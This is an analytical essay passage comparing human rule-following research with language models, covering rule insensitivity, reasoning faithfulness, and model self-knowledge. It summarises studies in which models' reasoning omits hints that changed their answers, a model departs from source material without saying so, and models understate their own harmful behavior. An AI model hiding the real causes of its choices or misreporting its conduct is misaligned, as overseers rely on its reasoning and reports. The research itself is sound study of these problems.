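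In rock–paper–scissors, GPT-5.2 almost always followed its rule, even after the rule began to lose it most of its games. But in the competing-pattern tests, without reasoning, it usually abandoned a fixed-reply instruction after one or two contrary replies, which carried no penalty. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the game, Galizio's participants stopped following instructions because of losses.

The tasks differ in many ways, but copying could explain much of this, because in the game GPT-5.2's own replies supported the rule while the results counted against it. If GPT-5.2 kept following the rule because it was copying those replies, adding a few choices of Alex to the record, without results, should loosen the rule more than another run of losses to Sam would.

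## Whether a model's words are separate from its other behavior

When GPT-5.2 kept choosing Sam, each choice was text, and so was any reasoning it wrote beforehand. A person in the same game would press a button and might also silently tell themselves which one to press. Behavior analysts explain insensitivity by treating the saying and the pressing as separate behaviors, each with its own causes.

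### Saying and pressing

A verbal repertoire is the set of things a person can say, treated as behavior with its own causes and consequences. If a participant's pressing depends on her telling herself "press fast", a change in the payoffs may not affect the pressing as long as she keeps saying it. Her words could not explain the pressing if saying and pressing were the same behavior, since "she pressed fast because she told herself to" would mean only that she pressed fast. The account therefore requires cases in which people respond without words, and cases in which changing the words changes the pressing.

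In *The Role of Verbal Behavior in Human Learning*, Bentall, Lowe and Beasty (1985) looked for responses that did not involve words in young children. Children in four age groups operated a device on fixed-interval schedules of 10 to 70 seconds, in which only the first response after the interval ends earns a reward.

| Age | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Infants who could not yet talk | A pause after each reward, then faster and faster responding until the next, as in other animals |
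| 2½ to 4 | Some features of both the younger and the older children's patterns |
| 5 to 6½, and 7½ to 9 | Either a high rate or a low rate, as in adults |

On a 30-second schedule, a child who responds every second makes about 30 responses for each reward, while a child who waits 30 seconds needs only one. Both earn rewards about equally often, so the rewards do little to change either habit. The older children who responded slowly described the task in terms of time, and some counted out the interval before responding.

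The counting is a rare visible case of self-instruction. But children change in many ways between infancy and age five, so comparing ages can't establish that language caused the difference. A child might also count because she is already waiting.

In *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior*, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982) directly changed what students wrote about a task. The students pressed two buttons for points worth money. One button gave points after an unpredictable number of presses, so faster pressing earned more. The other gave points for the first press after an unpredictable time, so faster pressing earned little extra. During breaks, the students completed sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to…". The experimenters shaped some students' guesses by awarding points for wording that came closer and closer to a target, such as "press slowly",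 and told other students what to write.

Students whose written guesses had been shaped by rewards pressed at the speed they had written down, even when that speed suited the payoffs badly. Telling students what to write had inconsistent effects on their pressing. How much a sentence controls behavior therefore seems to depend on how the person came to write it.

One objection is that a student who earns points for writing "press slowly" may conclude that the guess is right, whereas a student who copies out a sentence on request has no such evidence. Even so, one set of consequences changed what students wrote, and their pressing followed what they wrote even though a different set of consequences worked against it. This is good evidence that writing and pressing are two separate streams of behavior.

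Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz looked for private rules among people who had not been told how to respond correctly. Their 90 participants did a matching task, some with only general instructions and others with an explanation of how to respond correctly. At the end, about a third of those with general instructions believed that they had been following rules of their own, and these participants had behaved much like the group given the explanation.

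If the other two-thirds truly had no rule, the rule's full effect is one and a half times as large as the usual comparison shows. This correction assumes that people reported their rules accurately, but some may have looked back at what they had done and described it as a rule.

### One set of weights

A language model that reasons before it chooses produces both the reasoning and the choice as text:

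p(reasoning, choice | context) = p(reasoning | context) × p(choice | context, reasoning)

The same weights determine both factors on the right. An update that makes the model more likely to write "Sam is easier to beat" may therefore also make it more likely to choose Sam, even if the reward depended only on the sentence.

A language model therefore has no independent nonverbal baseline. Its training on human writing rules out a comparison like the one with infants, and its choices are themselves writing. Switching off the reasoning text makes a model write less before it acts, but the act is still verbal.

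The model still writes its reasoning before it chooses, so the reasoning is part of the context and can influence the choice much as an instruction in the prompt would. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 tries to find the best of ten options. The models tried only about a quarter of the options without reasoning text, while the two larger models tried 65% with it. Writing also gives a model more computation, so this result doesn't prove that the meaning of the words made the difference.

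A version of the experiment on shaped guesses could test this. A developer could reward one copy of a model for writing "Alex is easier to beat", adjusting the weights only to make those words more likely, and tell a second copy to write the same sentence. If the first copy then chose Alex, it might be responding to the sentence it had just written, or the training might have changed its choices directly. Unlike a person's thought before she presses the button, the sentence can be deleted before the model chooses. This would separate the two explanations, because the training would still affect the model's choice only if it had changed its choices directly.

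### Correct reasoning followed by a different action

Schmied and colleagues also told Gemma 2 27B to use a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In its usual form, the method gives each option a score:

score = average reward so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of tries, n is the number of times the player has tried that option, and c sets the size of the bonus for options the player knows little about. With c = 1, after 50 tries the bonus is about 0.4 for an option tried 25 times and about 2 for one tried once. The player should then pick the option with the highest score.

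The model had to write out the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time. It usually chose the best of the options it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction).

This resembles the instructed guesses. The prompt made the model write the calculation, as the experimenters made students write "press slowly", but the writing didn't reliably control what came next in either case. When the researchers had the model try every option first, it performed almost as well as the standard method, so its trouble was mostly with trying unfamiliar options. Rewarding smaller Gemma models for successful choices after reasoning made them explore more. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, so the gap may well be narrower in current models.

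Models can also describe a strategy correctly without playing it. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on rock–paper–scissors. The models described the ideal strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time, but their choices departed from it. When the researchers removed the meanings of the options, OpenAI's o1 favored the first position, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last.

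A model that learns to state the strategy of choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances won't necessarily learn to play it. To state the strategy, the model needs to give a high probability to a sentence about thirds, but to play it, the model needs to give "rock", "paper" and "scissors" a probability of one-third each when it makes a move.

Newer models are good at beating predictable opponents in the game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading models played 300-round games against 15 programmed opponents and won more often than people did. These wins don't show that the models can now play at random, because beating a predictable opponent requires finding and exploiting a pattern.

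Reasoning and action often do agree. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models stay faithful to source material when a task requires it. When a model's reasoning text explicitly favored staying faithful, the model almost always did. In about 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning gave grounds for overriding the task, for example that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it in its reasoning. The two models could therefore give similarly unfaithful answers, even though only Claude Sonnet's reasoning showed a visible self-instruction to do so.

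### Reasoning that omits a cause

Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favors a particular answer, to test whether a model's reasoning text mentions what influenced its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

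Young repeated the test on 12 newer and older open models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so low rates are not inevitable in reasoning models. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). In an experiment with a long record of choices, a model could likewise be copying its previous choices of Sam without mentioning them in its reasoning.

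In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning text with the answer that a user would see. The table covers 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning text and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning text | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
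| In neither | 11.8% |

These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for unrelated reasons, and some models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, the difference between the two texts is too large to ignore. Even if a model's words are not separate from its actions, it may produce both reasoning and an answer that leaves out much of that reasoning. Someone looking for self-instruction should therefore read the reasoning text rather than rely on the answer.

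Planted hints are artificial, but the omissions also occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing parts of a prompt and checking whether the model's behavior changes. It describes cases where the reasoning text omitted important parts of a decision. A rule could therefore control a choice without appearing in the reasoning, and a rule that does appear may be only one of several influences. The reasoning could still have affected the choice despite such omissions.

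### Describing habits that nobody described

Training a model only on examples of actions can also change what it says about itself. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, without describing it, and then asked the models about their behavior. For example, a model trained to write insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure", as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts.

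Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect with very small changes to the weights. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller certain rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for insecure code, and 66% or 56% for the secret word, depending on the word.

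A person who learns a habit from its consequences may be unable to describe it. But training these models on actions alone also changed what they said about themselves, perhaps because the same weights produce both their actions and their words. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. If that addition makes everything connected with risk more likely, the model will both take the gamble and answer "risk" when asked about itself, without needing to observe its own behavior.

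The researchers also found that the additions for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and that neither worked well in place of the other. This counts against a general ability to observe oneself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) treats accurate self-description as insufficient evidence of introspection, and proposes checking whether the decision and the report share an internal computation.

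Models know much less about how their ordinary behavior varies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how nine kinds of behavior changed from one situation to another. One measure was how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 would mean no such relation:

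| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. The models also understated their own harmful behavior.

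These results can be reconciled with the fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning on gambles gives a model one strong habit that a single word can describe, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about differences between many similar situations. The weaker result is probably more relevant to research on rules. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz could ask participants whether they had been following a rule and get answers that matched the participants' behavior. A model's reply to the same question might instead describe what an AI system would typically do.

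### The case for verbal mediation

Schlinger and colleagues see a much smaller gap between people and models. They hold that people solve problems through a series of verbal steps, spoken or silent, and that reasoning models "explicitly replicate" this process. In their example, the problem is to find how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given that golf balls make up half of his set of 16 and every second golf ball is blue. A reasoning model writes that there are 8 golf balls and then that 4 of them are blue, as a person might.

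In their account, each step prompts the next one and reinforces the one before it. They acknowledge that, in training, a reward for a correct answer can also strengthen a faulty earlier step. A different kind of training avoids this problem by scoring every step as well as the answer.

This account is strongest when the answer depends on an intermediate result. Once "8 golf balls" is in the context, the model only has to halve 8. But sentences can look like a solution without producing the answer, so one has to check whether the answer depended on them.

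*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using probes, small programs trained to read a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could find the final answer long before it was apparent in the reasoning text. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Stopping the models once a probe could predict the answer with high confidence shortened their output by up to 80% on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

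Verbal mediation therefore describes models better on hard problems than on easy ones. Choosing between Sam and Alex takes little calculation, so a model may have settled on Sam before it writes its reasons. That would help explain why extended reasoning did little to stop models from following the outdated rule. Asking the model to count recent wins and losses before choosing might give the reasoning more influence, though Gemma's behavior shows that a model can do a calculation correctly and then ignore the result.

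The comparison also fits a model's training better than its use. Success can reinforce a person's steps while she works, but not a deployed model's, because its weights stay fixed.

### Computation without words

Behavior analysts count silent speech as behavior, so they could try to treat a model's internal activity the same way. Researchers can detect some of what that activity contains. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes how to find the point where a model settles on its final answer, by cutting off its reasoning after each step and making it answer immediately. Probes could then detect that point from the internal activity alone.

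A person could say their silent speech aloud, but a model's internal activity is a large collection of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. If researchers use a probe to read "Sam" from those numbers, they have found the model's upcoming choice, not a rule behind it. To show that an unspoken rule influenced the choice, they would have to find activity that represents "Sam is the weaker player", change it, and see whether the choice changed too.

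Until they can do that, switching off the reasoning text is an imperfect way to remove self-instruction, because it removes the written rule but may leave internal computation that has the same effect. Similarly, a person told not to speak aloud may keep talking to themselves silently.

### Models that move

Robot models seem to restore the missing division between words and other behavior. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and it responds by moving a robot's arm rather than by producing sentences. But developers build such models on top of ones that have already learned from images and text, so a robot model is not equivalent to an infant who can't yet talk.

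*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested how two of these models respond to changes in wording. In simulations, the model π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, but "turn on the stove" worked only 6% of the time. The study compared hundreds of pairs of phrases, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

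A person who understood the instruction would treat these phrases as nearly equivalent. The robot's response looks more like a rat's response to a light, where one particular signal triggers a learned movement. On tasks from its fine-tuning, convoluted wording cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, convoluted wording did not measurably lower the success rate, which Watts and Cui interpret as a sign that the model uses language only where training has taught it to. Wording still mattered somewhat on those tasks, since the best phrases they found raised the success rate from 52% to 66%. They also cite earlier work in which robot models performed just as well with nonsensical instructions, because the models repeated a memorized movement whatever the words.

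Insensitivity in such a robot could therefore have nothing to do with a rule. Suppose it kept reaching for the left drawer after someone moved the cup to the right one. It might be following the outdated instruction, or it might be repeating a movement it would have made without any instruction. An experimenter would first have to show that changing "left" to "right" in the instruction changed the movement.

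Some robot models also write a plan before they move. Watts and Cui describe a method that simulates several possible movements and picks the one whose outcome best matches the robot's written plan. This check would be unnecessary if the robot's movements always matched its plan. Researchers could come closer to the experiment on shaped guesses with these robots than with a chatbot. They could reward the plans for one wording and the movements for a different result, then see whether the arm moved as the plan described or toward the rewarded result.
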